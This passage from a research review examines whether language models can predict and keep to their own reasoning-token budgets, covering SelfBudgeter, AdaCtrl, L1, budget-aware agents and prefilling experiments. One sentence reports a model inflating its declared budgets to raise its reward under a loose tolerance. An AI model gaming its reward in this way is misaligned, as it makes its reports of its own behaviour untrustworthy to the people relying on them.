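Models may leave reasoning out of their forecasts for several reasons. Training text contains many answers and many statements of how long tasks take people, but few records of how many thinking tokens a given model used on a given question. Reinforcement learning does expose a model to its own long reasoning, but a reward for correct answers doesn't train it to predict the length, and the model normally isn't shown a token count. A question also gives better clues to the length of the answer than to the length of the reasoning.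 A request for a sorting function suggests about 20 lines of code, but the number of false starts depends on the model. A prompt that asks how long "this task" will take may also lead the model to estimate the answer alone. No published experiment seems to have tested these explanations against each other. An easy start would be to ask for separate forecasts of the thinking and the answer.

Telling a model about its errors may improve its forecasts. After GPT-5 was told that it had overestimated one task by 4.2 times, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. However, Garikaparthi used different tasks before and after the feedback, which may explain some of the improvement.

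### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A forecast can be accurate because the model has information about its own habits, such as a tendency to check arithmetic three times, or because it identifies hard questions, which take almost any model longer.

Much of the evidence fits the second explanation. Garikaparthi collected 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder took less time, and asked four models which would take longer. GPT-5 was right on only two pairs. A model that judged length by difficulty would make these mistakes, but the evidence is thin. The other three models scored about 50%, and if all four were guessing, there would be about a 12% chance of at least one doing as badly as GPT-5. Some pairs also differed by less than a second. On randomly chosen pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other, the models were almost always right.

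In Bai and colleagues' study, human experts' ratings of how long a developer would need had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the agents' token use. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts, because it is a different statistic that usually comes out lower for the same strength of relationship. The experts' ratings seem to have been about as informative as the agents' own forecasts, even though the experts knew nothing about the agents.

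Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to rank groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. The correct ranking put questions the model answered correctly first, then ordered them by tokens used. Large models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better than models without a thinking stage, scoring 68.3% and 68.7% respectively. Training a model to reason at length evidently hadn't taught it which questions would make it do so. The score mixes correctness with length, though, and without an outside forecaster for comparison, it can't show whether the models used self-knowledge.

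Testing whether a model's length forecasts draw on self-knowledge requires two models. Model A forecasts how many tokens it will use on a set of questions, and model B sees the same prompt and forecasts A's token use. If B does as well as A, then A's forecasts contain nothing that another model couldn't work out from the question. If A does better, it may just be the better forecaster, so both models must also forecast B's token use. There is evidence of self-knowledge if each model forecasts its own lengths better than the other model does. Both also need the same examples of A's past lengths, because otherwise B could rank the questions perfectly and still forecast too low if A writes twice as much as most models.

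Such a test checks for what Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call privileged access, meaning that a model's report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal. They found that some apparent successes lack it. In one earlier experiment, a model sorted sentences according to a pattern in its own activations, with accuracy well above chance. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these did at least as well as the model. When they broke the link between the pattern and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

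Other results suggest that models can predict some of their own behaviour. According to Singh and colleagues, Binder and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than an equally informed outside model. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without any fine-tuning, asking them to predict, for example, a particular word of their own reply, or which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). When GPT-5.2 predicted its choices in the dilemmas without writing out any reasoning, its predictions matched the choices it made after reasoning more often than its immediate answers did. So a model may have some information about its conclusion before it starts reasoning. However, none of the tasks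 involved length, and a model could predict its conclusion without any idea of how many tokens it would take to reach it.

The available comparisons of length forecasts are indirect. Zheng and colleagues built forecasters of Vicuna-7B's response length from several models. With one training method, the forecaster built on Vicuna itself had an error of 84, and the one built on LLaMA-7B, the model Vicuna is based on, had an error of 81. With another method, Vicuna's error was much lower, at 73 against 127 for LLaMA-7B. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison included TIE, a forecaster that reads only the text of the task before a run. The agents forecast better than TIE in 17 of 24 combinations, but by about 10% at most. The agents had also inspected the files, which could explain this small advantage without any self-knowledge.

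A forecast based on apparent difficulty will miss questions that look easy but send the model into a long loop, like those Twist and colleagues saw on programming tasks. An early warning would save the most on these responses.

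## Can training make a model declare a budget and keep to it?

Training can make a small model declare a budget and usually finish near it. In the main published example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came within 50% of its own budget on about 96% of maths problems, and within 20% on about two thirds. It solved fewer problems than other versions trained in the same way, but it was already behind before it got any reward for keeping to its budget. Models can also learn to follow budgets set by others, including sizes that never came up in training. Almost all of this evidence comes from small models, and the one attempt with a much larger model did not succeed in the time available.

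### How SelfBudgeter learns to declare

Li and colleagues built SelfBudgeter on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. The number in SelfBudgeter's budget field covers the entire solution field that follows, including both the working and the final answer.

Before training, the researchers ran the original model on the training questions and recorded the length of each response and whether the answer was right. They used these results to set a maximum acceptable budget for each question. If the model solved a problem in 1,000 tokens, the maximum is 1,000, because that was enough. If it got the problem wrong, there is no maximum, because nobody knows how many tokens it needed.

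The researchers then fine-tuned the model to imitate 3,630 correct solutions. They filled each budget field with the solution's actual token count, so the model practised writing a number that matched the length of the text after it. The solutions came from GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH, and s1k-1.1, a set of hard problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Without this stage, the model often learned only the format.

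The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 maths problems, with five attempts at each. A response in the wrong format scored −1. Any other response scored the sum of a budget penalty and a control term.

The budget penalty is −0.4 if the declared budget exceeds the question's maximum, and zero otherwise. It discourages the model from declaring more tokens than the original model used to solve the same problem. The control term rewards a length close to the declared budget:

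if |ℓ − b| / b > α, control = s_min

otherwise, control = s_min + (s_max − s_min) × ½ × (1 + cos(π × |ℓ − b_best| / (2αb)))

Here ℓ is the actual length of the solution, b is the declared budget, and the tolerance α is the largest acceptable gap between them as a fraction of b. The term ranges from s_min to s_max, which are 0.5 and 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 and 0 for a wrong one. It is highest when the length is b_best, which equals (1 − α)b for a correct answer and (1 + α)b for a wrong one. Correctness has no separate term because these values already depend on it.

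Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the maximum acceptable budget is 1,000 tokens. The model declares 800 tokens, uses 700 and gets the answer right. The gap is 100/800, or 12.5%, which is within the tolerance. The best length is 0.8 × 800 = 640, so the fraction inside the cosine is 60/320 = 0.1875, and cos(0.1875π) is about 0.83. The control term is 0.5 + 0.5 × ½ × 1.83, or about 0.96. The declared budget is below the maximum, so there is no budget penalty and the reward is also 0.96. If the original model had solved the problem in 600 tokens, the declaration of 800 would exceed the maximum and the reward would fall to 0.56.

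The same declaration earns these rewards at other lengths:

| Realised length | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 640 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 700 | 0.96 | −0.46 |
| 800 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 900 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| 960 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A correct response that hits its budget exactly earns 0.75, less than one that is 20% under budget. A wrong response earns the most when it is 20% over budget, because the researchers wanted the model to think longer about problems it was failing. So this reward doesn't train the model to treat its declared budget as a ceiling, and it pushes the model to overshoot on problems it tends to get wrong. Correct answers still always earn more than wrong ones, since the lowest reward for a correct answer is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the highest for a wrong one is zero.

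The control term also depends only on how the length compares with the declared budget, so a model can raise it either by adjusting its length to the budget or by declaring a budget that matches what it was going to write anyway. In the main training run, the tolerance shrank from 6 to 0.1, because a fixed, loose tolerance had led the model to inflate its budgets.

### Accuracy and length

SelfBudgeter writes much less than the model it started from, with similar or better accuracy. The table's figures are averages over three runs, taken from the version Li and colleagues published in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. MATH500 is a sample of 500 MATH problems, and AIME 2025 is a later edition of the competition used in earlier tests.

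| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.5B | 73.1%, 2,865 tokens | 74.9%, 5,327 tokens | 22.2%, 14,444 tokens |
| SelfBudgeter, 1.5B | 84.1%, 1,232 tokens | 78.5%, 2,327 tokens | 21.1%, 4,288 tokens |
| Original, 7B | 87.1%, 1,918 tokens | 86.7%, 5,387 tokens | 28.9%, 22,159 tokens |
| SelfBudgeter, 7B | 90.3%, 991 tokens | 86.9%, 2,667 tokens | 30.0%, 12,242 tokens |

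The small differences on AIME mean little. The competition has 30 problems, so three runs make 90 attempts, and the two 1.5B models differ by one correct answer.

Not all of the improvement comes from the budgets. Li and colleagues also trained a version with rewards for format and correctness alone, without the two budget terms. On the easy problems in GSM8K, it scored 84.6% with 1,258 tokens, practically the same as the full method, so the budget terms added nothing measurable and ordinary reinforcement learning explains the gain. On the harder AIME problems, it scored 20.0% and used 11,095 tokens, against 4,288 for the full method, so the budget terms accounted for most of the shortening there.

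Much of the text that SelfBudgeter cut was filler. The researchers compared the two 1.5B models' responses to GSM8K problems that both solved and on which SelfBudgeter's response was less than 70% as long as the other model's. In 96% of these cases, SelfBudgeter's response was shorter because it dropped filler such as "Hmm, okay", and in the rest because it used a more efficient solution.

### How closely the lengths match the declarations

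A model can give shorter responses without keeping to its declared budget. Li and colleagues report that 96% of responses were within 50% of the declared budget and 65.4% were within 20%, so about one in three missed it by more than 20%. These figures don't separate overshoots from undershoots, so an operator can't use them to work out how often the model would exceed a limit.

These figures come from a variant whose fine-tuning stage used only GSM8K solutions, not from the model in the accuracy table, for which the researchers don't appear to give a band rate. A second variant used only the long s1k solutions. The next table gives the match rate for both variants, which is the share of responses within 50% of the declared budget. "Before" means after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, and "after" means after reinforcement learning with a fixed tolerance of 0.2.

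| Variant | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K match | MATH accuracy | MATH match | MATH length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K data, before | 72.0% | 85.8% | 64.7% | 41.2% | 3,043 |
| GSM8K data, after | 76.3% | 97.7% | 63.5% | 95.8% | 780 |
| s1k data, before | 82.5% | 21.8% | 76.6% | 23.3% | 4,001 |
| s1k data, after | 81.5% | 70.7% | 74.2% | 78.4% | 919 |

After training, the GSM8K variant matched its budget on 95.8% of MATH problems and solved 63.5% of them, while the s1k variant matched on 78.4% and solved 74.2%. Most of the accuracy gap evidently came from the fine-tuning data rather than from a trade-off between keeping to a budget and getting the answer right. A much stronger model wrote the s1k solutions, which averaged 7,677 tokens, against 837 for the GSM8K ones. The s1k variant was already 11.9 points more accurate on MATH before either model had received any reward for matching. Reinforcement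 learning then raised the match rate by about 55 points in both variants and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in one and 2.5 in the other.

The gap in match rates is harder to explain. The s1k variant may have needed more training, since it started from a lower rate and the researchers tested it after 475 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 699 for the other variant. Neither variant was both more accurate and better at keeping to its budget than the other. A proper test for a trade-off would start from one fine-tuned model, vary only how strongly the reward favours matching, and compare accuracy. The closest comparison is a pair of runs with a tolerance of 0.5 instead of 0.2, but match rates and accuracy each changed by less than two points, too little to reveal much.

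The match rates also lack a baseline showing how well a model would score by always declaring the same budget. On GSM8K, the GSM8K variant wrote 524 tokens on average. A model that always declared 500 would match whenever it wrote between 250 and 750, which could easily cover most responses to problems so similar to one another. SelfBudgeter didn't declare the same budget for everything, since its average declaration rose steadily from GSM8K through the five difficulty levels of MATH to AIME. But without the baseline, it is unclear how much of the 97.7% reflects judgement about the individual question.

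Imitation alone produced an 85.8% match on GSM8K, but a lower one on the more varied MATH problems. Reinforcement learning may have improved the MATH figure partly by removing long, rambling responses, since lengths are easier to predict when no response runs to many thousands of tokens.

### Declaring easy or hard instead of a number

A model can also be trained to declare a coarse level. In *AdaCtrl*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without a separate thinking stage, to start each response with the tag "[Easy]" or "[Hard]". For the fine-tuning stage, they paired 4,000 easy problems with the easy tag followed by the model's own short solutions, and 4,000 hard problems with the hard tag followed by long solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

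During reinforcement learning, the model then attempted each problem 16 times. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A problem counted as easy for the model at that point in training if the share of correct attempts exceeded a threshold. A response with the right tag earned another 0.5. Responses tagged easy also earned up to 0.5 for being short compared with the longest attempt. The tag is therefore mainly a prediction of whether the model will usually get the problem right. Its link to length comes from the fine-tuning examples and the reward for short responses tagged easy.

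The trained model tagged over 99% of GSM8K problems and 76% of MATH500 problems as easy, and most AIME problems as hard. Huang and colleagues then supplied the tag themselves and left the question the same:

| Tag | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | 91.0%, 349 tokens | 74.0%, 3,196 tokens | 21.3%, 16,890 tokens | 19.2%, 15,749 tokens |
| Easy | 90.8%, 314 tokens | 70.8%, 653 tokens | 14.6%, 1,652 tokens | 10.0%, 896 tokens |
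| Hard | 92.6%, 2,058 tokens | 71.2%, 5,960 tokens | 21.7%, 17,563 tokens | 22.1%, 16,115 tokens |

Changing the tag from easy to hard made responses between 6.5 and 18 times as long. This is strong evidence that the tag controls length, probably because training tied each tag to a distinct style of solution. But responses with the hard tag were about 2,000 tokens long on GSM8K and 17,600 on AIME 2024. Like an effort setting, the tag lets a user change the length without specifying a number of tokens.

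The headline reductions in response length in *AdaCtrl* overstate the effect of its tag rewards. Huang and colleagues report that responses were 91% shorter on GSM8K and 62% shorter on MATH500 than those of a comparison model, but that model had learned only from long solutions. A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same fine-tuning, including the tags, but was rewarded only for correctness. AdaCtrl's responses were 6% shorter than that model's on GSM8K, 16% shorter on MATH500 and about the same length on AIME, and its accuracy was 0.3 to 4.6 points higher. Most of the reduction in length came from fine-tuning on a mixture of short and long examples.

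### Training on requested budgets

When a researcher sets the budget at random, the model has to change how much it writes to earn the reward, because it can't adjust the number to suit its habits. Training on requested budgets is therefore a cleaner test of whether a model can learn to keep to a budget, although it doesn't teach the model to choose one.

The best-known example is L1. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, took a 1.5B reasoning model and added "Think for n tokens" to each maths problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

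reward = correct − 0.0003 × |n − ℓ|

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the requested budget and ℓ is the realised length. A correct response of 1,400 tokens to a request for 1,000 earns 1 − 0.0003 × 400 = 0.88. The penalty depends on the number of tokens, so a miss of 100 costs the same on a budget of 200 as on one of 4,000, whereas SelfBudgeter measures the miss as a fraction of the budget.

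After 700 training steps, the average length on maths problems was about 3% off the requested length. The root-mean-square error, in which overshoots and undershoots don't cancel, was 18%, and fell to 10% after another 500 steps. If the 10% figure covers individual responses, at least three quarters of them must have been within 20% of the requested length, since more large misses would have produced a higher error. For SelfBudgeter, which declares its own budgets, the share was 65.4%, though the models and tests differed.

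The extra 500 steps made the model slightly less accurate at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that keeping more strictly to the budget left it less room to think longer about harder problems. This is better evidence of a trade-off than SelfBudgeter's two variants, because it compares the same model before and after further training.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a maximum. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns 0.5 + 0.0003 × (n − ℓ), limited to between 0 and 1, where n is the maximum and ℓ is the number of tokens used. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens, a correct response earns 0.62 if it uses 600 and 0.38 if it uses 1,400. L1-Max matched the accuracy of a comparable model trained without length rewards, while the exact version scored about one point lower. L1-Max also often used half as many tokens as the exact version. The maximum is still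 a soft limit, because the penalty for exceeding it is gradual.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* includes a smaller experiment of the same kind, after its main finding that DeepSeek-R1 disregards token targets in the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded it for keeping to a requested budget. The model followed budgets better than before, but was less accurate than the same model trained without budgets. The researchers suggest that tracking length may be an extra burden on the model. A simpler possibility is that some budgets were too short for any model to solve the puzzle within them.

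### Budgets for agents

An agent has to spread its budget over many steps, and earlier tests found that a running counter in the prompt made little difference to untrained agents. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues tested whether training changes this in an Apple study, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out everyday requests in simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a simple grid world. The prompt gave the total budget, and after every turn the agent saw how much remained. For AppWorld, they trained a separate model for each type of budget, which limited turns, calls to the apps or generated tokens.

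The untrained 9B model finished within its token budget on fewer than half of its attempts. Training on task success alone improved this, but that model used about the same number of tokens whatever the budget. Models that lost reward for exceeding the budget finished within it more often and solved more tasks within it. They also used more turns and tokens when the budget was larger and when the task was harder, while their number of app calls depended mostly on the task. Some of the trained agents adapted how they worked as well as when they stopped, making about 1.9 app calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns and about 1.5 with a budget of 32.

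The study compared several ways to penalize overspending, and the choice mattered. Take an agent that solves its task but uses 120% of its budget:

| Reward rule | Solves task at 120% of budget | Fails within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual linear penalty | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gradual sigmoid penalty | 0.8 | 0 |
| No reward if over budget | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty if over budget | −1 | 0 |

The fixed penalty, which Lamb and colleagues took from the training of Kimi K3, gives an agent a higher reward for failing within budget than for succeeding outside it. Agents trained this way generally kept to their budgets most often, but they solved fewer tasks within budget than the best method, by an average of 6.0 percentage points. The average gap was 3.3 points for the rule that only withholds the reward, and it was largest for the linear penalty, at 14.0 points. It was smallest, at 2.9 points, when a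 linear penalty was combined with a second penalty that rose for budgets the agent broke often.

Cutting off every response at the budget during training worked less well than letting responses run over and giving those no reward, with an average gap of 7.6 points instead of 3.3. This is probably because a model that is always cut off never gets a lower score for the tokens it would have written past the limit. A penalty is therefore better than a hard cap for training a model to stop by itself.

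The behaviour carried over to new conditions. The AppWorld models, trained on six budget sizes, also adapted to sizes in between and, for turns and app calls, to sizes above and below the training range. Agents trained on turn budgets kept most of their advantage over the untrained model on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, without further training. The researchers gave ASTRA the same coding interface as AppWorld, so it was not entirely new to the agents.

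No method kept to every budget, and Lamb and colleagues write that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff". Most of their comparisons rest on a single training run, so the ranking of the closest methods could change with more runs. Every trained agent also saw its remaining budget, so the study can't show how well an agent would keep to a budget that was only stated at the start, as in SelfBudgeter.

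### Larger models, other subjects and longer answers

SelfBudgeter, AdaCtrl, L1 and the Apple agents all have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The most direct evidence on a larger model comes from *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), which trained QwQ-32B using a length reward modelled on L1's, with requested budgets of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. The model got better at maths and programming, but its length errors shrank much more slowly than in trials with 1.5B and 7B models, and it didn't learn to keep strictly to its budget before the run ended.

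Jaghouar and colleagues don't know why, and suggest that a heavier weight on length might have helped. The model's size is only one possible explanation. QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, which may have made its behavior harder to change, and it was trained with a learning rate less than a third of L1's. Developers have not given up on the approach. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 steps of training with L1's exact reward and 100 with its maximum version, on budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Large models can also learn coarser settings, such as effort levels. According to Lamb and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers trained a separate model for each level and then combined them into one.

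The other main restriction is that L1 was trained only on maths. Its average error rose from 3% on maths to 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge. The further 500 steps of maths training cut these to 11% and 24%. The largest errors came when the model was asked to think for much longer than a factual question needs. A model that chooses its own budget could avoid that problem, but SelfBudgeter offers little evidence either way. Li and colleagues tested it on science questions from GPQA and commonsense reasoning problems from SCoRE, but they don't appear to report how well its lengths matched its declarations. They do report that it wrote 72% fewer tokens than the original model on GPQA and 62% fewer on SCoRE, while scoring 2.4 points lower on GPQA and 6.1 points higher on SCoRE.

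None of these models declares or follows a budget for thinking alone. SelfBudgeter's declared budget covers both the working and the answer, L1's reward counts the whole output, and the Apple agents' token budgets include the code they write. The final answer to a maths problem is usually short, so the total is close to the number of thinking tokens. But if a model thinks for 800 tokens and then writes a 3,000-token report, an accurate declaration would be 3,800 tokens, and the user would still not know how much of that was thinking.

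## Does the declared number set the length or only predict it?

The declared number probably partly sets the length and partly just predicts it. Among models trained to declare token budgets, only SelfBudgeter seems to have a published test of this. Raising the number without changing the question makes its responses longer, but apparently by less than the close match between its own numbers and response lengths would suggest. Much of that match may exist because the question affects both the number and the length.

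### How a question can produce the match

A hard question can raise both the declared number and the length, so the two can agree even if the number has no effect on the thinking.

Suppose a model declares and uses 400 tokens on easy questions, and declares and uses 2,000 on hard ones. Its observational slope is the difference in realised length divided by the difference in declared number, or (2,000 − 400) / (2,000 − 400) = 1. With more than two kinds of question, it is the slope of the straight line that best fits realised length against declared number.

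A researcher then prefills 2,000 on an easy question, and the model uses 700 tokens. The declared number rises by 1,600 and the length by 300, so the intervention slope is 300/1,600, or about 0.19. If the slope is the same on hard questions, prefilling 400 on one shortens the thinking from 2,000 tokens to 1,700.

The table compares this model with two others that behave identically when they choose the number themselves.

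| Question | Number in the field | Length if the number has no effect | Length if the slope is 0.19 | Length if the number sets the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 (own) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Hard | 2,000 (own) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Easy | 2,000 (prefilled) | 400 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Hard | 400 (prefilled) | 2,000 | 1,700 | 400 |

Ordinary use of the models produces only the first two rows, so no amount of it would tell them apart.

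For the middle model, the realised length is 0.19 times the number in the field plus an amount that depends on the question. That amount is 325 tokens for easy questions (400 − 0.1875 × 400) and 1,625 for hard ones (2,000 − 0.1875 × 2,000). From easy to hard questions, it rises by 1,300 tokens while the model's own declaration rises by 1,600, a slope of 0.81. Adding the 0.19 from the number in the field gives the observational slope of 1.

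Training can also teach a model to keep its responses near a certain length, so a number can be close to that length without affecting it. Developers usually limit response length during reinforcement learning, and a response that reaches the limit without an answer gets no reward. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models on maths with such a limit, then tested them on AIME problems with a much higher one. Gemma4-E2B averaged 6,850 tokens before training, 1,050 after training with a limit of about 1,000, and 1,900 after training with a limit of about 2,000. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B averaged 1,010 and 1,970 after training with the same two limits.

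The prompts in those runs didn't state the limit. If a model trained this way had also learned to open every response with "I will use 2,000 tokens", it would seem to keep to its budget on average, and deleting the line might not change the response length. The training limit can't explain an observational slope, though, because it is the same for every question.

### SelfBudgeter's own numbers and prefilled ones

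When SelfBudgeter chose the number itself, Li and colleagues found a slope of 1.025 on MATH500 (95% confidence interval 0.947 to 1.104) and 0.793 on GSM8K (0.751 to 0.835). Both slopes are observational, and the invented model whose number has no effect also has a slope of one, so Li and colleagues are wrong that a slope near one "validates the efficacy of the budget control mechanism".

The lower slope on GSM8K has at least two possible explanations. GSM8K problems are more alike than those in MATH500, so more of the variation in the declared numbers may be noise, which would flatten the fitted line. The reward could also have lowered the slope, because it favoured correct answers that finished 20% under budget. A model that always finished 20% under budget would have a slope of 0.8 even if the declared number fully controlled the length. An intervention slope slightly below one would therefore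 not count as a failure for this model.

Li and colleagues also intervened by prefilling the budget field with 13 values from 50 to 2,000 tokens. They used each value on every question in MATH500 and the GSM8K test set and measured the average response length. Average length rose roughly in a straight line with the prefilled number. The questions were the same at every value, so difficulty can't explain the rise. In the text they call the slope "moderate" without giving its value, and they show the fitted lines only in a graph. The fitted length at a budget of zero was much lower for GSM8K than for MATH500.

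In SelfBudgeter, both the declared number and the question affect length. The number would set the length by itself if the slope were one and the intercept zero. The intercepts differ, so the question still contributes when the number is fixed, as with the 325 and 1,625 tokens in the invented example.

A prefilled number can show how a model responds to its own, because a language model continues from the text in its context, and nothing in the network records whether the model or a user wrote a given token. For the same question, SelfBudgeter's possible continuations have the same probabilities whether it writes 800 in the field or a researcher puts the same tokens there. The only difference is which questions the number accompanies. The researchers put 2,000 on every question, including easy ones for which SelfBudgeter would rarely choose it.

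That difference offers another explanation for the moderate slope. The tested version writes about 524 tokens on an average GSM8K problem and 780 on an average MATH problem. Many of the prefilled values are far from those lengths, so the model probably had little training on them. Some are also hard to meet, because a competition problem may not have a 50-token solution that the model can find, and a two-step word problem offers little to write about for 2,000 tokens. The slope could be close to one near the model's usual lengths and close to zero elsewhere, and a single line fitted from 50 to 2,000 tokens would average the two slopes. The untrained Qwen3-8B showed such a pattern with requested budgets, with a slope close to one at the low end but only 0.39 over the whole range Verma tested.

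Qwen3-8B's result also means a moderate slope needn't come from the budget training. Li and colleagues would have to prefill the same numbers before and after reinforcement learning to find out what the training added, and they don't appear to have done so.

The fine-tuning stage alone probably gives the declared number some influence over the solution's length. The number in each fine-tuning example was the solution's actual token count. Because the model learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the number, it can learn to use the number to help predict where the solution ends. It can use the number without counting tokens, for instance by writing more tersely after a small one.

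Li and colleagues suggest that users could convert a desired length into the number to prefill, which they describe as "deterministic length control". The different intercepts make this harder, because users would need to know in advance whether a question was easy or hard. Suppose the slope is 0.4 and the intercept is 300 tokens for easy questions and 600 for hard ones. To get 700 tokens, a user would have to prefill 1,000 on an easy question, since (700 − 300) / 0.4 = 1,000, but only 250 on a hard one. The lines also describe averages over whole test sets, so single responses could fall far from them.

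An earlier version of the paper reports an intervention on a different model, L1-Max. Li and colleagues trained their own copy and asked it for at most 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens. It averaged between 569 and 742 tokens on GSM8K, with no steady rise as the limit increased, and between 1,533 and 1,601 on MATH. The MATH average was about three times the 512-token limit and barely changed when the limit was seven times as high, although a model may finish well below a maximum. This copy was trained for only 280 steps, so the original L1-Max may follow the limits better.

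The share of the copy's GSM8K responses within 50% of the requested number nonetheless fell from 65% at 512 tokens to 3% at 3,600, because the model wrote about the same amount each time, and that amount happened to be near 512. Li and colleagues compare these rates with SelfBudgeter's and conclude that SelfBudgeter keeps to its limits better. But SelfBudgeter chose its own numbers, while L1-Max was given them, so the comparison can't show which model's number has more effect on its length.

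### Mentioning a budget and stating its size

A budget statement could shorten thinking because of the number it contains or simply because it mentions a budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues inserted the sentence "You have a N-token reasoning budget" right after the marker that opens the model's thinking. They set N to 4,000 or 16,000, while the real limit stayed at 64,000 tokens. The model normally writes the text in that position, so this is close to prefilling a declaration, although the sentence addresses the model as "you".

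On AIME problems, adding a sentence that stated a thinking budget cut Qwen3.5-4B's average length by 14%, from 27,300 tokens to 23,400. Changing the number in that sentence had almost no effect on length (the intervention slope was about zero). Accuracy hardly changed. Moving the sentence to the user's message or the system prompt made little difference.

The researchers also trained two versions of the model with the sentence in place, one always with 4,000 and the other always with 16,000, and cut off responses at that length during training. They then tested each version under the 64,000-token limit:

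| Version | Length without the sentence | Length with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained, 4,000 in the sentence | 27,300 | 23,400 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Not trained, 16,000 in the sentence | 27,300 | 23,400 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Trained with 4,000 | 5,600 | 2,500 | 52.2% | 38.3% |
| Trained with 16,000 | 10,600 | 9,300 | 65.0% | 59.4% |

In the version trained with 4,000, the sentence more than halved the length. Because that version was trained with no other number, it may have learned to be brief whenever the sentence appears, whatever number it contains, and might respond the same way to 16,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues don't report that test. Both versions also wrote far less than the original model when no budget was in their context, so most of the shortening didn't depend on the sentence being there.

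### A first word that changes the length

A small piece of text at the start can make a model's reasoning longer or shorter. In *Beyond the Opening* (October 2026), Liu, Yan and colleagues studied the first token of the reasoning in three models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, including the 1.5B model that SelfBudgeter started from. On GSM8K, more than nine in ten responses begin with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer.

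That pattern could also have a common cause, because a hard question might prompt both an "Okay" and a long response. The researchers therefore made the model begin with each of the four words on every question. The difference in length remained, so the first word affects the length.

They then tested whether the first word works only through the text that comes right after it. They took a response that began with "Okay" or "Alright", kept its first 200 tokens, and changed only the first one to "To" or "First". The other 199 tokens stayed exactly as they were, and the model continued from there. The table gives the average number of tokens the models then wrote on GSM8K:

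| Model | Original first word | "To" instead | "First" instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

Accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points, so the shorter responses weren't simply broken. The opposite change, from "To" or "First" to "Okay" or "Alright", made the remaining working longer, from 48 tokens to about 500 for the 1.5B model. If an odd first word merely disrupted the model, it probably wouldn't shift the length both ways. The effect was weaker on programming problems, where switching to "To" or "First" after 200 tokens shortened the rest by only 5% to 13%.

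The first word keeps its influence partly through attention, which lets a network use information from earlier tokens when it scores the next one. Liu and colleagues compared the models' scores for the next token under "First" and "Okay", with the rest of the text the same. The 10% of positions where the scores differed most accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. When they stopped the network from attending to the first word at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" responses on maths problems shrank by 51% to 96%. Blocking attention to the first word at every third position had less effect, even though it affected more positions.

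So a declared number could directly affect which tokens the model chooses hundreds of steps later, including whether it chooses the end marker, without first having to change the response's opening sentences. The study doesn't show that a number does this, and there are reasons to think it would work differently from a first word.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate "Okay" and "First", which don't state a length, with different ways of writing. In their examples, responses that begin with "Okay" check the result repeatedly, while those that begin with "First" go straight through the solution. A model can continue in either style without tracking how many tokens it has used. To write 800 tokens rather than 900, it would need an estimate of that count, because no familiar style corresponds to the difference. A declared number might therefore work as a rough switch,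 with small numbers leading to terse solutions and large ones to repeated checking. The easy and hard tags in AdaCtrl had a large effect of this kind. A rough switch would produce a positive intervention slope over a wide range, as in SelfBudgeter, but changing the number from 800 to 900 might have almost no effect.

### An experiment that would settle it

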